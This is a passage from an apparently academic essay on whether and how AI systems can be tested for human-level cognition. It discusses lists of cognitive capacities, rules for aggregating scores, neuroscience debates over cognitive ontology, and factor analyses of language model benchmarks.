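Fourati's 58 for GPT-5 is one point above the total that Hendrycks and colleagues give. On his measure, a machine with nine scores of 100 and one of 0 would get a little under 40, instead of the plain average of 90. The measure also changes how much developers gain from a given improvement. Raising GPT-5's score for storing memories from 0 to 30 would add only 3 points to the plain average, but Fourati shows that it would raise his measure substantially.

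GPT-5 has a zero among its ten scores, so its geometric mean should be 0, but the table gives 16. Fourati replaces zeros with a tiny positive number to keep the formula working, and the result depends on which number he picks. A number a hundred times smaller would have lowered the 16 to about 10, although no test of GPT-5 could have detected the difference between the two replacements.

He also argues that his scores resemble those on hard reasoning benchmarks. He gives GPT-5 a score of 24, which is closer than 58 to the 18 per cent that GPT-5 Pro achieved on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles. This is weak support, because a percentage of puzzles solved and an average over ten domains are on different scales. His case for penalising gaps is better, since excellent mathematics doesn't help someone who forgets every conversation. But a machine with 100 in every domain scores 100 for any value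 of *p*, so Fourati's measure can detect a missing ability but not whether the machine can use two abilities at once.

### What success on a fragment shows about the mechanism

Harnad sets aside models of fragments because there are more ways to produce a fragment than the whole. The same reason counts against relying on separate scores. Every mechanism that can both converse and walk would pass a test of conversation, but so would many that cannot walk. Each ability that a tester adds can therefore only narrow the set of mechanisms that pass. Similarly, it is much easier to find a physical theory that fits the swing of a pendulum than one that fits all of mechanics. Harnad accepts that several mechanisms might remain even after a test of every ability.

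The argument matters little to someone who only wants to know whether a robot can fasten a coat, since she can test that directly. It also weakens as the list of tests grows, because a machine that passes them all must have a mechanism that works for every one. That mechanism could still be a set of separate programs with a switch that picks the right one for each test. But such a machine would fail any task that needed two of the programs together, so adding combined tasks to the list answers much of Harnad's worry.

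Harnad allows that some fragments may be self-sufficient modules, which would later fit into a model of the whole. Testing a module separately would lose little, but the tester would have to know which abilities are modules, and Harnad gives no way to tell.

### Locating a failure

People who test parts can reply that a single verdict on the whole capacity doesn't show an engineer what to fix. Suppose two robots try to hold a conversation while walking across a kitchen.

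| | Walking alone | Conversation alone | Both, if independent | Both, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System D | 95% | 60% | 57% | 57% |
| System E | 95% | 95% | 90% | 55% |

The separate scores show that D needs to get better at conversation, while E has the parts but cannot combine them. A tester who saw only the last column would think the two robots had much the same problem. She still needs that column, because E looks excellent without it.

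Separate scores can also show when a model succeeds only through a workaround. Hendrycks and colleagues describe how developers compensate for a model's inability to store memories by giving it a very long text to consult each time. The model may then pass a test that lasts an afternoon, but they say this method fails on work that builds up over days or weeks. Testing memory separately would reveal the weakness sooner.

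### Where to stop dividing

Any entry can be divided again, so a tester needs a rule for when to stop. Fastening a button involves gripping it, lining it up with the hole and pushing it through, and gripping involves closing the fingers and judging the pressure.

Dividing a capacity until its parts are simple is a good rule for explaining people, but it suits a behavioural test badly. Cummins holds that an analysis has to end in capacities that researchers can explain by how the system is built. Baddeley took a similar approach to the "central executive", his name for whatever controls attention. Critics called it a homunculus, a little man in the head who does all the difficult work. Baddeley answered that he would list the homunculus's jobs and explain them one by one until it was no longer needed. But what counts as simple depends on the system, since a calculator can add two long numbers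 in one step and a child needs many. Burnell and colleagues also note that developers often do not disclose how their systems work internally.

A more practical rule is to stop when further division would make the scores unreliable. Suppose a tester can run 1,000 trials and the machine succeeds in about 80 per cent of them. With ten entries, each gets 100 trials and a margin of error of about 8 percentage points either way. With 100 entries, each gets ten trials and the margin grows to about 25 points, too wide to distinguish a good machine from a mediocre one. But this rule only limits how many entries she can use, and she could score "moves the left arm" very reliably without learning anything of interest.

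The third rule is to stop when a further division predicts nothing new. Burnell and colleagues use a similar rule to justify separating learning from memory. A system may recall old facts but fail to take in new ones, or take in new facts and later lose them, and a single score would not show which fault it has. In Baddeley's research, treating the ability to do two tasks at once as a separate capacity met this rule. He and his colleagues examined 32 patients with frontal lobe damage, half of whom behaved in a disordered way in daily life. Two standard tests could not distinguish the two halves, but a test of doing two tasks at once could. Task switching did not meet the rule. Baddeley had also expected it to be a single capacity, but it now looks to him like several.

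Fourati's method shows why the rule for combining scores affects the result. GPT-5 scored 60 per cent for auditory processing, with full marks for recognising speech and none for rhythm or musical judgment. When Fourati applied the geometric mean to the narrower abilities, the score fell to nearly zero. Under such a strict average, each ability added to the list is another chance of a zero, so listing musical judgment separately can make a competent listener fail.

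I think the third rule is the best, with reliability as a limit on it. It explains why a list for people can leave out stopping and turning round while a list for robots can't, since only among robots would those scores vary enough to predict anything. It also makes the right amount of detail depend on what the tester wants to predict. Six of Zhou and colleagues' 18 scales may be enough to predict success on benchmark questions, but someone trying to repair a model might still want the other twelve. But a tester can apply the rule only after measuring both the parts and the whole, so she has to begin with a list that may be wrong.

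## Whether finding the right list is the unsolved scientific question

A critic could say that if a tester's list may be wrong, she should not begin until cognitive science has found the right one. Set out in full, the worry is this:

1. A test of human-level cognition needs a list of capacities.
2. The list has to be the one that a finished cognitive science would use.
3. Cognitive science is still looking for that list.

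Therefore nobody can settle on a test until the science is finished.

Most of the published argument is about the state of the science, and it strongly supports the claim that researchers have no agreed list. The worry also depends on the assumption that a test must use the list a finished science would provide, which is easy to accept without noticing.

### Everyday categories and causal ones

Researchers who want to explain a capacity usually begin by using ordinary language to describe what people do. Cummins warns that ordinary terms may distort or cut across the causally important categories. He compares this with the temptation in biology to assume that the traits we find interesting must correspond neatly to genes.

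Suppose that people use one process to find both the word "kettle" and the memory of where they left the kettle, and another process to time their replies. The everyday distinction between speaking and remembering would then split the first process in two and group one part with the unrelated timing process as "speaking". A tester who scored speaking and memory separately would unknowingly measure the first process twice.

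Defenders of everyday categories reply that people explain and predict one another so well in terms of beliefs and desires that these terms can't be fundamentally mistaken. Cummins answers that Ptolemy's astronomy also predicted a great deal, although it put the earth at the centre of the universe. The comparison shows only that the everyday list could be wrong. Many researchers turned to brain scans to find out whether it is.

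### The search for a new list in brain scans

A cognitive ontology is the set of mental capacities that a science assumes to exist. Philosophers also use the term for the study of which capacities a science should assume. The current debate dates from a 2005 paper by the neuroscientists Cathy Price and Karl Friston. The philosopher Colin Klein explains their main example in *Cognitive Ontology and Region- versus Network-oriented Analyses* (2012). A region on the underside of the brain, towards the back left, is more active when people look at words than at checkerboards, and other researchers had concluded that its function was to recognise written words. But the region is also active when people name pictures or patches of colour, or read braille.

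Price and Friston thought the label was the problem, and proposed describing the region's job more abstractly, as "sensorimotor integration", or combining perception with movement. They hoped that with enough such labels, anyone could predict the active region from the function and the function from the region. Hutto, Peeters and Segundo-Ortin (2017), in *Cognitive ontology in flux*, point out that the project assumes this two-way match, which not everybody accepts.

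Klein objects that the new label is too vague, because nearly all of the brain's outer layer combines perception with movement. He compares the region to a diesel truck's piston, which usually drives the truck forward but slows it down when the engine brake is on. A description that covers both jobs would be true of everything under the bonnet. Klein would rather keep the specific descriptions and say what else has to be active for each one to apply. The abstract label would be even less useful to a tester, because it covers both threading a needle and reading a shopping list aloud, which "speaking" at least tells apart.

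The psychologist Russell Poldrack found further evidence of the mismatch in 2006, when he analysed 3,222 imaging studies. Broca's area, which textbooks associate with language, was active more often in other tasks than in language tasks. He and his colleagues later proposed deriving the categories from the data. They used a method related to factor analysis to describe patterns of brain activity along six unfamiliar psychological dimensions.

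Poldrack also worked on a 2010 study, led by Agatha Lenartowicz, that checked some existing categories. The team collected scans from experiments on four supposed parts of self-control (choosing a response, holding one back, switching tasks and working memory) and tested whether a program could tell from the scans which part an experiment was about. The program did fairly well for most of them but poorly for task switching. Klein takes this as a reason to consider dropping task switching from the list. Baddeley had also come to doubt that it was a single capacity, based on behavioural evidence.

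The philosopher Michael Anderson has collected the broadest evidence that brain regions serve many tasks. Anderson and Pessoa (2011), in *Quantifying the diversity of neural activations in individual brain regions*, surveyed 1,138 experiments from eleven domains, including language, vision, reasoning and carrying out actions. They divided the brain into small regions, mostly spheres with a radius of one centimetre. Of the 595 regions active in at least five experiments, only two served a single domain, which in both cases was carrying out actions.

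Their figures also show that a scan reveals little about what a person is doing. If the eleven domains are equally likely beforehand, each has a probability of 1/11, or about 9 per cent. Someone who sees activity in one of the 595 regions can guess the domain that activates it most. On average, seeing the activity multiplies that domain's probability by 4.45, to about 40 per cent, so even the best guess would be wrong about 60 per cent of the time.

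Anderson explains this by proposing that the brain supports new abilities by combining old regions in new ways. In *Neural Reuse in the Evolution and Development of the Brain*, Anderson and Penner-Wilger (2012) compared the networks that different domains use. On a scale from 0 to 1, pairs of domains overlapped by an average of 0.60 in their regions but only 0.09 in the links between regions that tend to be active together. Random networks of the same size would overlap by 0.50 in regions and 0.14 in links. A list of capacities might therefore match networks in the brain even if it doesn't match single regions.

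Anderson's survey may also miss some finer specialisation, because each of his small regions contains many millions of neurons. *Convergent and selective representations of pain, appetitive processes, aversive processes* (2026) divides one part of the brain, the insula, into zones that respond across several kinds of task and zones that are more selective.

### The circle between list and evidence

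Researchers must assign each experiment to a domain before they can count how many domains a brain region serves. Anderson and Pessoa took their domains from BrainMap, a database with its own categories for experiments. If a region is active in both language and reasoning, either the region is versatile or the line between the two domains is in the wrong place. A region that only kept things in order would appear to serve both, because sentences and arguments both depend on order. Anderson and Pessoa accept that each region might perform a single operation that many tasks require.

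Researchers sort brain data by a list of capacities and then use the data to test that list. Cummins complains that reports of brain scans describe the tasks almost entirely in the old vocabulary. *Atlases of cognition with large-scale human brain mapping* (2018), for example, labelled almost 7,000 brain maps from 837 people with terms from a ready-made vocabulary, then trained a program to recover the terms from the maps. The program could learn to recognise the concepts in that vocabulary but could not propose missing ones. *The morphospace of the brain-cognition organisation* (2024) describes the field's theories and experiments as "recursively validated".

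Scientists can find brain activity for almost any category that they can turn into a task, so finding it is weak evidence that the category belongs on the list. The faculties of phrenology, the nineteenth-century practice of judging character from the shape of the skull, are an example. *An empirical, 21st century evaluation of phrenology* matches these faculties to modern imaging studies. "Amativeness", the impulse to reproduce, corresponds to experiments in which people look at a romantic partner, and "Love of Approbation" to experiments in which they judge themselves and others. In both cases the researchers found brain areas associated with the task.

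The list can also determine how researchers interpret a result. Klein describes two teams that compared brain activity while people looked at faces and at houses. One team treated recognising faces as a separate task and concluded that the brain has a special module for it. The other treated recognising faces and recognising houses as two cases of recognising objects, and interpreted the same contrast as a difference within one process.

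In *Language and/or memory*, Piai, Madan and Francken (2025) explain why more detailed brain data do not free researchers from circular reasoning. They draw on earlier work by Francken with the philosophers Marc Slors and Carl Craver. A researcher can observe memory only through a task, so she needs a reason to believe that the task measures memory. She might check whether two memory tasks engage the same mechanism in the brain. But two mechanisms can look alike on a scan and differ in their electrical activity, so she has to decide how closely to compare them. She also has to decide where a mechanism ends. For example, some brain rhythms change before people see a picture they are about to name, and this change may be part of finding the word or only a condition that makes finding it possible. She makes both decisions using her idea of what memory is, which is the idea she wanted to check.

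The reasoning is not completely circular, though. Lenartowicz and her colleagues sorted their scans by the existing categories, and task switching still did badly. Evidence can therefore count against an entry even when researchers used that entry to organise the evidence. Finding out what should replace the entry is much harder.

### The border between language and memory

Piai and colleagues use the border between language and memory as a detailed example. They consider only two narrow abilities: finding a word and recalling something from a recent episode, such as a word on a list learned ten minutes ago.

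Doctors have long had reasons to separate speech and memory. In the 1860s they described patients who had lost articulate speech, and in the 1950s patients who had lost recent memory. Later studies of single patients found some who could find words but could not recall events they had experienced, and others who could recall events but could not find words. If each ability can survive the loss of the other, they are probably distinct.

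Group studies have made the border less clear. Hilverman and Duff tested three people whose severe amnesia had lasted more than 17 years after damage to the hippocampus, which people need to form new memories. Interviews with a speech therapist and standard tests had found no language problem. Yet the three named fewer pictures correctly than ten healthy people did. They said "I don't know" more often and were less accurate with less familiar words.

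Eikelboom and colleagues combined studies of people with primary progressive aphasia, a disease that gradually destroys language. Doctors do not give this diagnosis to someone who has a prominent memory impairment at the beginning. The patients still did worse than healthy people on memory tests, including tests that used pictures instead of words, so trouble with words can't be the whole explanation.

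Neither result proves that language and memory share a mechanism. The amnesia study had only three patients. Two had suffered a lack of oxygen and the third a brain infection, and either can damage more than the hippocampus. The damage in progressive aphasia also spreads through the brain over time. Piai and colleagues accept that researchers would have to rule out such explanations before concluding that the mechanism is shared.

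The evidence from brain scans is equally mixed. An automated analysis of many studies mapped the brain areas linked to language and those linked to memory, and the two maps correlated at 0.37. An area's link to language therefore accounts for only about 14 per cent (0.37 squared) of the variation in its link to memory. The maps overlap, but nobody has said how much overlap would justify merging the two domains. Overlap alone would be a poor rule. *Neuroimaging evidence for a network sampling theory of individual differences* (2021) reports that twelve parts of an intelligence test activated largely the same areas, with an average overlap of 0.8 between pairs. A tester who merged abilities on this basis would have to put the whole test under one heading.

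Electrical recordings seem more favourable to merging. In one kind of experiment, participants get the beginning of a sentence, such as "The farmer milked a", and then name a picture of a cow. They can find the word before the picture appears, which they can't do after "The child drew a". When they do find the word early, rhythms of roughly 8 to 25 cycles a second weaken at the side and front of the brain. Similar changes occur when people recognise something they have seen before.

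Piai and colleagues first claim that the brain uses the same infrastructure to retrieve words and episodes. Later in the paper they examine this claim and withdraw the inference that language and memory are one domain. The recordings are consistent with several relationships between the two, and a tester would need to arrange the list of capacities differently for each.

| If language is ... | the tester should ... |
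|---|---|
| the same capacity as memory | merge the two headings |
| a kind of memory, or part of it | put language under memory |
| dependent on memory | keep two headings, and check memory before blaming language |
| influenced by memory | keep two headings, and give the language tasks similar memory demands |

All four arrangements could contain the same tasks. In each, the tester would ask a machine to name pictures, retell a story and recall a list.

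Piai and colleagues also polled the audience when they presented this material at a neuropsychology workshop in January 2024. Eighty-nine people took part, though not everyone answered every question. Most of those who answered thought that overlap in brain areas was not a good criterion for calling the two kinds of retrieval one domain. Most also rejected overlap in impairment, although the field relies heavily on both. They disagreed about how far neuroscience should change the list of capacities, and about how closely researchers should look for differences that matter. An informal poll at one workshop can't represent a whole field, but these answers would be surprising from specialists who had a settled list.

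### What follows for speaking and moving

Speaking is something a whole person does. *Context-sensitive computational mechanistic explanation in cognitive neuroscience* groups it with paying attention and using a tool, as abilities that neuroscientists want to explain by breaking them down into components. There is no more reason to expect a single mechanism for speaking than for other things a whole person does, such as shopping.

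A low score for speaking may not reflect a fault in a single faculty. A machine that can't name a sextant may never have learned the word, or may have learned it and failed to retrieve it. If it can pick "sextant" from a list of four names, retrieval is more likely the problem. A tester can check this without deciding whether naming belongs to language or memory.

The choice of heading does affect the total score if each heading carries a fixed share of it, as in Hendrycks and colleagues' list. Moving picture naming from a heading with five tasks to one with twenty would make it count for much less. But the choice of tasks may matter more than the headings. The three people with amnesia had passed standard language tests, and their difficulty appeared only when researchers examined their naming more closely.

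Movement is hard to separate from planning in much the same way. Nine experiments in Anderson and Pessoa's survey activated a small region towards the back of the right side of the brain. After the two researchers adjusted for the number of experiments in each domain, 42 per cent of the region's activity came from imagining actions, 27 per cent from carrying them out, 20 per cent from reasoning and 11 per cent from working memory. Imagining how to turn a coat round is close to planning to do it, so a person may use some of the same parts of the brain to plan the movement and to make it.

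Anderson and Penner-Wilger describe a spot near the front of the brain, on the left, that is active both when people keep track of their fingers and when they think about numbers. In a wider search, it was also active in 80 tasks, most classed as cognition and only 11 as action. Stimulating some of the areas associated with fingers can disrupt both abilities, which is better evidence than a scan because it suggests the areas contribute to both.

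The two regions involved only in carrying out actions give some support for keeping movement separate. However, the evidence comes from five experiments for one region and nine for the other, and regions with more experiments tended to be involved in more domains. Burnell and colleagues' distinction between choosing an action and carrying it out may therefore not match a division in the human brain, but a tester can still use it to score the two separately.

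### Realists, revisionists, pluralists and pragmatists

Realists think that some of the capacities cognitive science is looking for are natural kinds, groupings that exist whether or not anybody has named them. Gold is a natural kind, but weeds are not, because a weed is a plant that a gardener doesn't want. García, Salcedo-Gómez and Vázquez-del-Mercado (2024) defend this view in *Cognitive Capacities as Functional Natural Kinds*. They argue that a model can predict people's test results without capturing how their minds are organised, and that cognitive science aims to capture that organisation.

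García and colleagues identify a capacity by its function, roughly what it does with information, and by how its parts work together. For example, psychologists divide working memory into parts that briefly hold sounds, parts that handle images and a part that controls them. A capacity defined this way can be real even if it has no single location in the brain, so Anderson's evidence does not refute their view. García and colleagues want a list of capacities that is independent of neuroscience's categories, although they think a full explanation will probably need neuroscience.

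The view offers limited help to someone writing a test. García and colleagues assume that distinct capacities exist and work out what sort of thing they would be. Researchers would have to show case by case which ones are natural kinds. None would be if the mind turned out to be too interconnected to divide into separate capacities, though García and colleagues consider this extremely unlikely.

Revisionists expect neuroscience to change the list. The best reason, given by Krickel and Goddu in *Cognitive ontology in terms of cognitive homology*, is that categories such as attention and memory came from armchair introspection and centre on human beings. Nobody devised them to pick out mechanisms, so it would be a coincidence if they did so accurately. Krickel and Goddu report broad agreement that many of these categories need revision, but not on how much. Conservatives think modest changes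 will produce a neat match between capacities and the brain. Radicals expect few neat matches and want to derive new categories from brain data.

However, everyday language is not always to blame for a poor match. *Computational complexity as a potential limitation on brain–behaviour mapping* (2025) gives the example of the "Big Five" personality traits, which researchers derived statistically from data on thousands of people but which do not match brain structure reliably either. Revisionists also face a circular problem, because the existing list shapes the evidence they would use to revise it. Cummins thinks the most radical programme is almost impossible at present, because almost everything researchers want to explain is described in the old terms.

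Pluralists think there may be no single right list. Piai and colleagues tentatively favour this view, and their best evidence is historical. Psychologists invented categories such as learning, intelligence and personality in the twentieth century, or gave the words radically new meanings. They study motivation partly because it matters in Western societies. Techniques such as factor analysis and brain scanning also influenced which categories they introduced. If the categories depend so much on culture and techniques, different people are unlikely to arrive at the same ones.

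On this view, the worry about testing is much weaker, because there is no final list to wait for. But testers then have to say what their lists are for. A doctor predicting the course of Alzheimer's disease may need to divide memory differently from a researcher studying how healthy brains store facts. "Human-level cognition" does not specify a purpose, so two testers could use different lists, reach opposite verdicts and both be right.

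Pragmatists ask only whether a list is useful. Francken, who is also a pluralist, proposes a way to build such a list in *How to build a cognitive ontology* and illustrates it with an invented example about working memory.

1. Collect the tasks that researchers use to study working memory, such as repeating digits forwards, repeating them backwards, and spotting when an item matches one from a few steps earlier.
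2. Group the tasks in several ways, for example by their history, by the brain activity they produce, and by how similar experts think they are.
3. Decide how much each grouping should count for the purpose at hand, and combine them.
4. Try out the result in its intended use.
5. Name the groups. In the example they become "maintenance", for holding items in mind, and "manipulation", for working on them.

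A list built in this way avoids entries as broad as "memory", which lead people to treat different things as the same, without giving every task its own entry, in which case people can learn nothing from a score beyond that task. Francken does not think that the groups need to match hidden structures in the mind. Francken argues against realists that nobody has a neutral way to find such structures in the brain, and that assuming one correct grouping rules out pluralism from the start.

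The weighting is the weak point, because Francken leaves both the statistics and the final evaluation to future research. Two groups could therefore give the same evidence different weights and produce different lists. The same problem arose with Systems A and B, but there it concerned the tasks, and here it concerns the reasons for grouping them. Still, the weights would be public, so a critic could say which one she would change. Burnell and colleagues are similarly practical in declining to call their own list definitive.

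### Whether a test must wait for the finished list

The dispute matters to a tester only if her test depends on how it is resolved. Cognitive scientists are looking for the right list by testing people. Hilverman and Duff, for example, needed a naming test to discover that people with amnesia have trouble finding words. If no test were any good until the list was right, the science could never have started, and nobody would have any reason to believe that the present list was wrong.

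A test for human-level cognition can be provisional, like other scientific tests, although a critic might object that "this machine has human-level cognition" sounds like a final verdict. A tester can report that a machine reached human level on a published list and say that she will gradually correct the list as results come in. Cummins makes a related point about psychology as a whole, noting that the life sciences made a great deal of progress before anyone knew how physical matter could be alive.

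How good the list has to be depends on what the tester wants to conclude. Suppose a machine takes 100 telephone bookings for a hotel and gets 95 right, as many as the staff do. The tester needs a clear description of the task and a fair comparison to conclude that the machine takes bookings as well as the staff, but doesn't need a theory of the mind.

To conclude that it will handle complaints equally well, she also needs her list to group tasks so that success on some predicts success on others. The list doesn't have to be the one a finished science would use. Zhou and colleagues' scales predicted fairly well which questions models would answer on unfamiliar benchmarks, though nobody has shown that those scales are the true divisions of cognition. But predictions from bad groupings will sometimes fail. A tester who relied on the standard language tests would have wrongly predicted normal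 picture naming in the three people with amnesia.

The worry is justified if she wants to conclude that the machine does the job using the same capacities as the hotel staff. That is a claim about how both do the job, and she can't support it with a list of capacities that may not match the actual causes of their performance. Many people who say "human-level cognition" probably mean something this strong. Until the science is much further along, they would do better to claim only that the machine matches people on stated tasks.

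### A human list for a different kind of machine

Even a perfect list of human capacities might describe a machine badly. The list might explain why certain abilities go together in people, but an engineer could still build a machine that, like System A, has some of them without the others.

A machine's abilities can also be more closely connected than a person's. The voice system described earlier chains three programs, the first of which transcribes speech. If that program gets unusual names wrong, the system will misstate them when repeating a sentence, book tables under the wrong name, and later be unable to say who called. On a list of human abilities, these errors would appear as weaknesses in speech, comprehension and memory, although an engineer could fix them all by replacing one program.

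García and colleagues' realism leaves some room for a shared list. They write about humans and other animals, but they identify capacities by function and leave open how a brain carries them out. If a machine stored and recalled episodes in an organised way that matched a person's, it might have the same capacity without anything like a hippocampus. But a tester would have to show that the organisation matched, and a few correct answers wouldn't be enough to show this.

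A human list is still the right choice for comparing a machine with people, because the tester wants to know whether it can do what they do. The voice system's failures are real even though they have a single cause, and a guest can still lose a booking because of them. But to predict where the machine will fail next, the tester needs to group tasks by how the machine succeeds and fails at them, which may put repeating a sentence and remembering a caller together.

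## How test results can correct the list

A tester needs a list of capacities to choose her tests, but she can learn which of a machine's failures go together only by testing it. The main way around this problem is to start with a rough list, test machines with it, and change the list where the results don't fit. The new list will also have faults, and the next round of tests may reveal some of them. Scientists once faced a similar problem in trying to measure heat.

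### How thermometers and the idea of temperature improved each other

The philosopher of science Hasok Chang describes that problem in *Inventing Temperature* (2004). Suppose an eighteenth-century scientist wants to know whether mercury expands evenly as it gets hotter. She has to compare its volume with its temperature, but she can't measure temperature without a thermometer, and she can't trust a thermometer until she knows how the liquid in it expands. On Chang's account, scientists solved this problem gradually.

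1. They began with touch. People mostly agree that boiling water is hotter than a bath, and a bath hotter than snow.
2. They built thermoscopes, glass tubes in which air or liquid moves as it warms. These had no numbers, and people trusted them because they mostly agreed with touch.
3. They then used thermoscopes to correct touch. Lukewarm water feels warm to a cold hand and cool to a hot one, but a thermoscope gives the same reading both times.
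4. They looked for events that always happen at the same temperature, such as water boiling, and divided the range between two of them into degrees. Boiling turned out to vary with air pressure and even with the vessel, so they had to specify how to boil the water.
5. They compared liquids. When a mercury thermometer reads 50, an alcohol one reads about 44 and a water one about 26. In the 1840s the French physicist Victor Regnault asked which kind of thermometer at least agreed with others of its kind. Mercury thermometers made from different glass differed by several degrees at high temperatures, while air thermometers filled to different densities agreed closely, so he preferred air.
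6. Lord Kelvin defined temperature by the relation between heat and work, without reference to any particular substance. Physicists could then correct the air thermometer as well.

Chang calls this process epistemic iteration. At each stage, scientists used an imperfect standard to build a better one, then used the better one to correct the first. An everyday word such as "speaking" could be the starting point, as touch was for temperature. It is good enough to suggest the first tests, and their results may show that it needs correcting.

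### A web of predictions

In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955), Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl proposed checking tests of constructs, which are qualities such as anxiety that nobody can observe directly, against a network of predictions. Psychologists have no fixed point, like the boiling point of water, to calibrate such tests against. A theory connects the construct to other constructs and to things people can observe, and each connection gives a prediction that the test's results might contradict.

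Researchers might predict, for example, that systems that score well on a test of conversational ability will also please strangers who talk to them, that their scores will fall when the conversation has a delay, and that their scores will be only weakly related to their skill at long division. Each correct prediction is some evidence both for the test and for the idea that conversational ability is a single thing. A failed prediction is harder to interpret, because the test may measure something else, the theory behind the prediction may be wrong, or somebody may have run the experiment badly.

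*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) applies the idea to benchmarks. Two mathematics benchmarks should correlate more strongly with each other than with a geography quiz. If every benchmark correlates equally with every other, the scores don't justify listing mathematical reasoning separately from a general ability to do well on benchmarks.

### Where the comparison with temperature fails

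People agreed well enough about which of two things was hotter that the makers of thermoscopes could check their instruments against those judgments. Testers don't agree on whether System A, which reads aloud, or System B, which converses, speaks better. The early scientists were also looking for a single quantity, whereas nobody knows how many abilities belong on a list of cognitive capacities.

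It is also much easier to check that two things have the same temperature than that a person and a machine have the same reasoning ability. If a bowl of soup and an iron bar are at the same temperature, no heat flows between them when they touch, whatever they are made of. There is no equivalent check for a person and a machine with the same score on a reasoning test.

AI models also change, whereas water boils as it did in 1750. Developers replace models within months and may train the next one on questions a tester has published. Testers may therefore never settle on a final list, even if they keep revising it, but they can still tell whether one version predicts results better than another.

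### A small example

Suppose a researcher gives 500 adults and 500 independently built robots four tests: repeating a spoken sentence, describing a photograph aloud, stepping left or right on command, and picking up a coin. On the everyday list, the first two count as speaking and the others as moving. The researcher calculates how strongly scores on each pair of tests correlate, separately for the adults and the robots.

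| Pair of tests | People | Robots |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating and describing (both "speaking") | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Stepping and picking up (both "moving") | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Repeating and stepping | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Describing and picking up | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Repeating and picking up | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Describing and stepping | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Factor analysis, the method behind the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model, fits these figures with a weak general ability *G* and strong broad abilities *B* (*S* is again whatever is specific to one test):

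score = √0.1 × *G* + √0.6 × *B* + √0.3 × *S*

Among people, the tests that share a broad ability are the two speaking tests and the two moving tests, as the everyday list suggests.

The same equation fits the robots, but the broad abilities are different. Scores for repeating a sentence now correlate with scores for stepping on command, and scores for describing a photograph with scores for picking up a coin. Factor analysis doesn't show what these abilities are, so the researcher has to infer them. They are probably speech recognition, which a robot needs to repeat a sentence or obey a command, and vision, which it needs to describe a photograph or find a coin.

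The human grouping is therefore almost useless for predicting what a robot can do. If scores follow a bell curve, a person who is above average at repeating has about a 75 per cent chance of being above average at describing, while a robot has about a 53 per cent chance. If all six correlations among the robots had been 0.1, no grouping would have helped much, and the researcher would have done best to report the four tests separately.

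Psychologists say that a test has measurement invariance if it measures the same thing in different groups. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) treats this as necessary for comparing the groups. Without it, the researcher can still report that robots drop more coins than people do, but she can't average the first two tests and report that robots have less of the ability that the average measures in people.

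### What the scores of language models show

*Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) was an early attempt to find such groupings in real scores. The team analysed the results of 29 language models on 27 tasks. Three factors accounted for 82 per cent of the variation, and the team named them comprehension, reasoning and language modelling (predicting the next piece of text). A second statistical method produced nearly the same groups.

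Some tasks did not group as expected. The team had labelled TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, as a test of knowledge, but its scores grouped with those of the reasoning tasks. Two tests of deductive reasoning were only weakly linked to the reasoning group. Models with extra training in following instructions tended to be better at reasoning and worse at language modelling, which is a good reason to score the two separately. However, 29 models are very few for this kind of analysis, and the three factors fitted the data poorly by the usual standards.

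Larger studies have mostly found one dominant factor. Kearns describes a 2024 study in which Ilić and Gignac grouped benchmarks by the human abilities in the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model and tested the grouping on 591 AI models. The grouping did not fit the results. They fit a general factor, which accounted for about 66 per cent of the variation, and a second factor that mixed reading and writing with specialist knowledge. The human grouping also failed in the invented example, but for a different reason. Here, the benchmarks correlated at 0.73 on average, so the models' scores rose and fell together almost regardless of the subject.

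Kearns suspected that this general factor largely reflected model size. A standard analysis of 4,395 models tested on 19 tasks produced one factor that accounted for 72 per cent of the shared variation and was clearly related to size. Kearns then built size into the analysis and allowed for scores following an S-shaped curve, since they can't fall much below guessing or rise above 100 per cent. This produced three main factors, which accounted for 41, 36 and 14 per cent. The first was strongest on simple counting and reading tables, the second on sarcasm and common-sense judgments, and the third on keeping track of several steps.

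Kearns concludes that size created the illusion of a general factor. But his results suggest that the curve was at least as responsible, because a version that included the curve but not size gave almost the same three factors. These factors predicted unseen tasks somewhat better on average than an earlier method did, but the difference could be due to chance.

*AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) compared six possible structures, using more than 4,000 models from the same public leaderboard. A general ability plus a separate ability for each benchmark predicted held-out answers best, scoring 0.95 on the scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A single general ability scored 0.90. The most flexible structure fitted the data best by a standard measure but scored 0.77 on held-out answers. A tester who chose her list by its fit to past scores would therefore have picked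 one of the worst predictors.

Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, found a similar conflict in newer models. Zhu asked whether benchmarks of paid professional work measure anything that academic benchmarks miss. The main analysis covered 96 model configurations with scores on all twelve benchmarks. The usual rules for counting factors gave only one, and the work benchmarks did not form a separate group. But three factors did slightly better than one when Zhu hid one benchmark and predicted its scores from the rest. This advantage held for simple linear methods, which predicted best, and reversed for methods based on decision trees.

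Zhu also mentions a study that found eight factors in the scores of 60 models on 44 benchmarks. He attributes such disagreements partly to researchers' rules for when to stop counting factors. So far, the scores support a strong general factor in language models but do not establish how many narrower abilities a list should add to it.

### When people and machines find different things hard

A factor can also hide differences within a single test. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, again found a general factor, in 156 models on ten benchmarks. They also gave ten models a test of working memory in which the player opens boxes to find hidden tokens and should avoid boxes already known to be empty. Eleven people working from memory scored 0.88 out of 1 on a hard version with pictures, and people made almost no mistakes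 when they could see a record of their moves.

The models always had this record, yet several scored close to zero on the hard version. Haznitrama and colleagues conclude that models struggle to use information they already have, whereas people struggle to remember it. But GPT-5's score rose from 0.631 to 0.989 when the researchers added a text description to the pictures, which suggests that many of its errors came from misreading the pictures. Either way, a list for machines should not treat what this test measures as a single capacity.

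Personality questionnaires show an even clearer mismatch. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) describes earlier studies in which language models often agreed with both a statement and its opposite, and their answers did not fall into the five traits found in people. The fault may lie partly in the questionnaires. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) cites research that looked for values in models' free writing and largely found the human pattern. As Cronbach and Meehl pointed out, a failed prediction can count against either the test or the construct.

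### How eighteen abilities became eight

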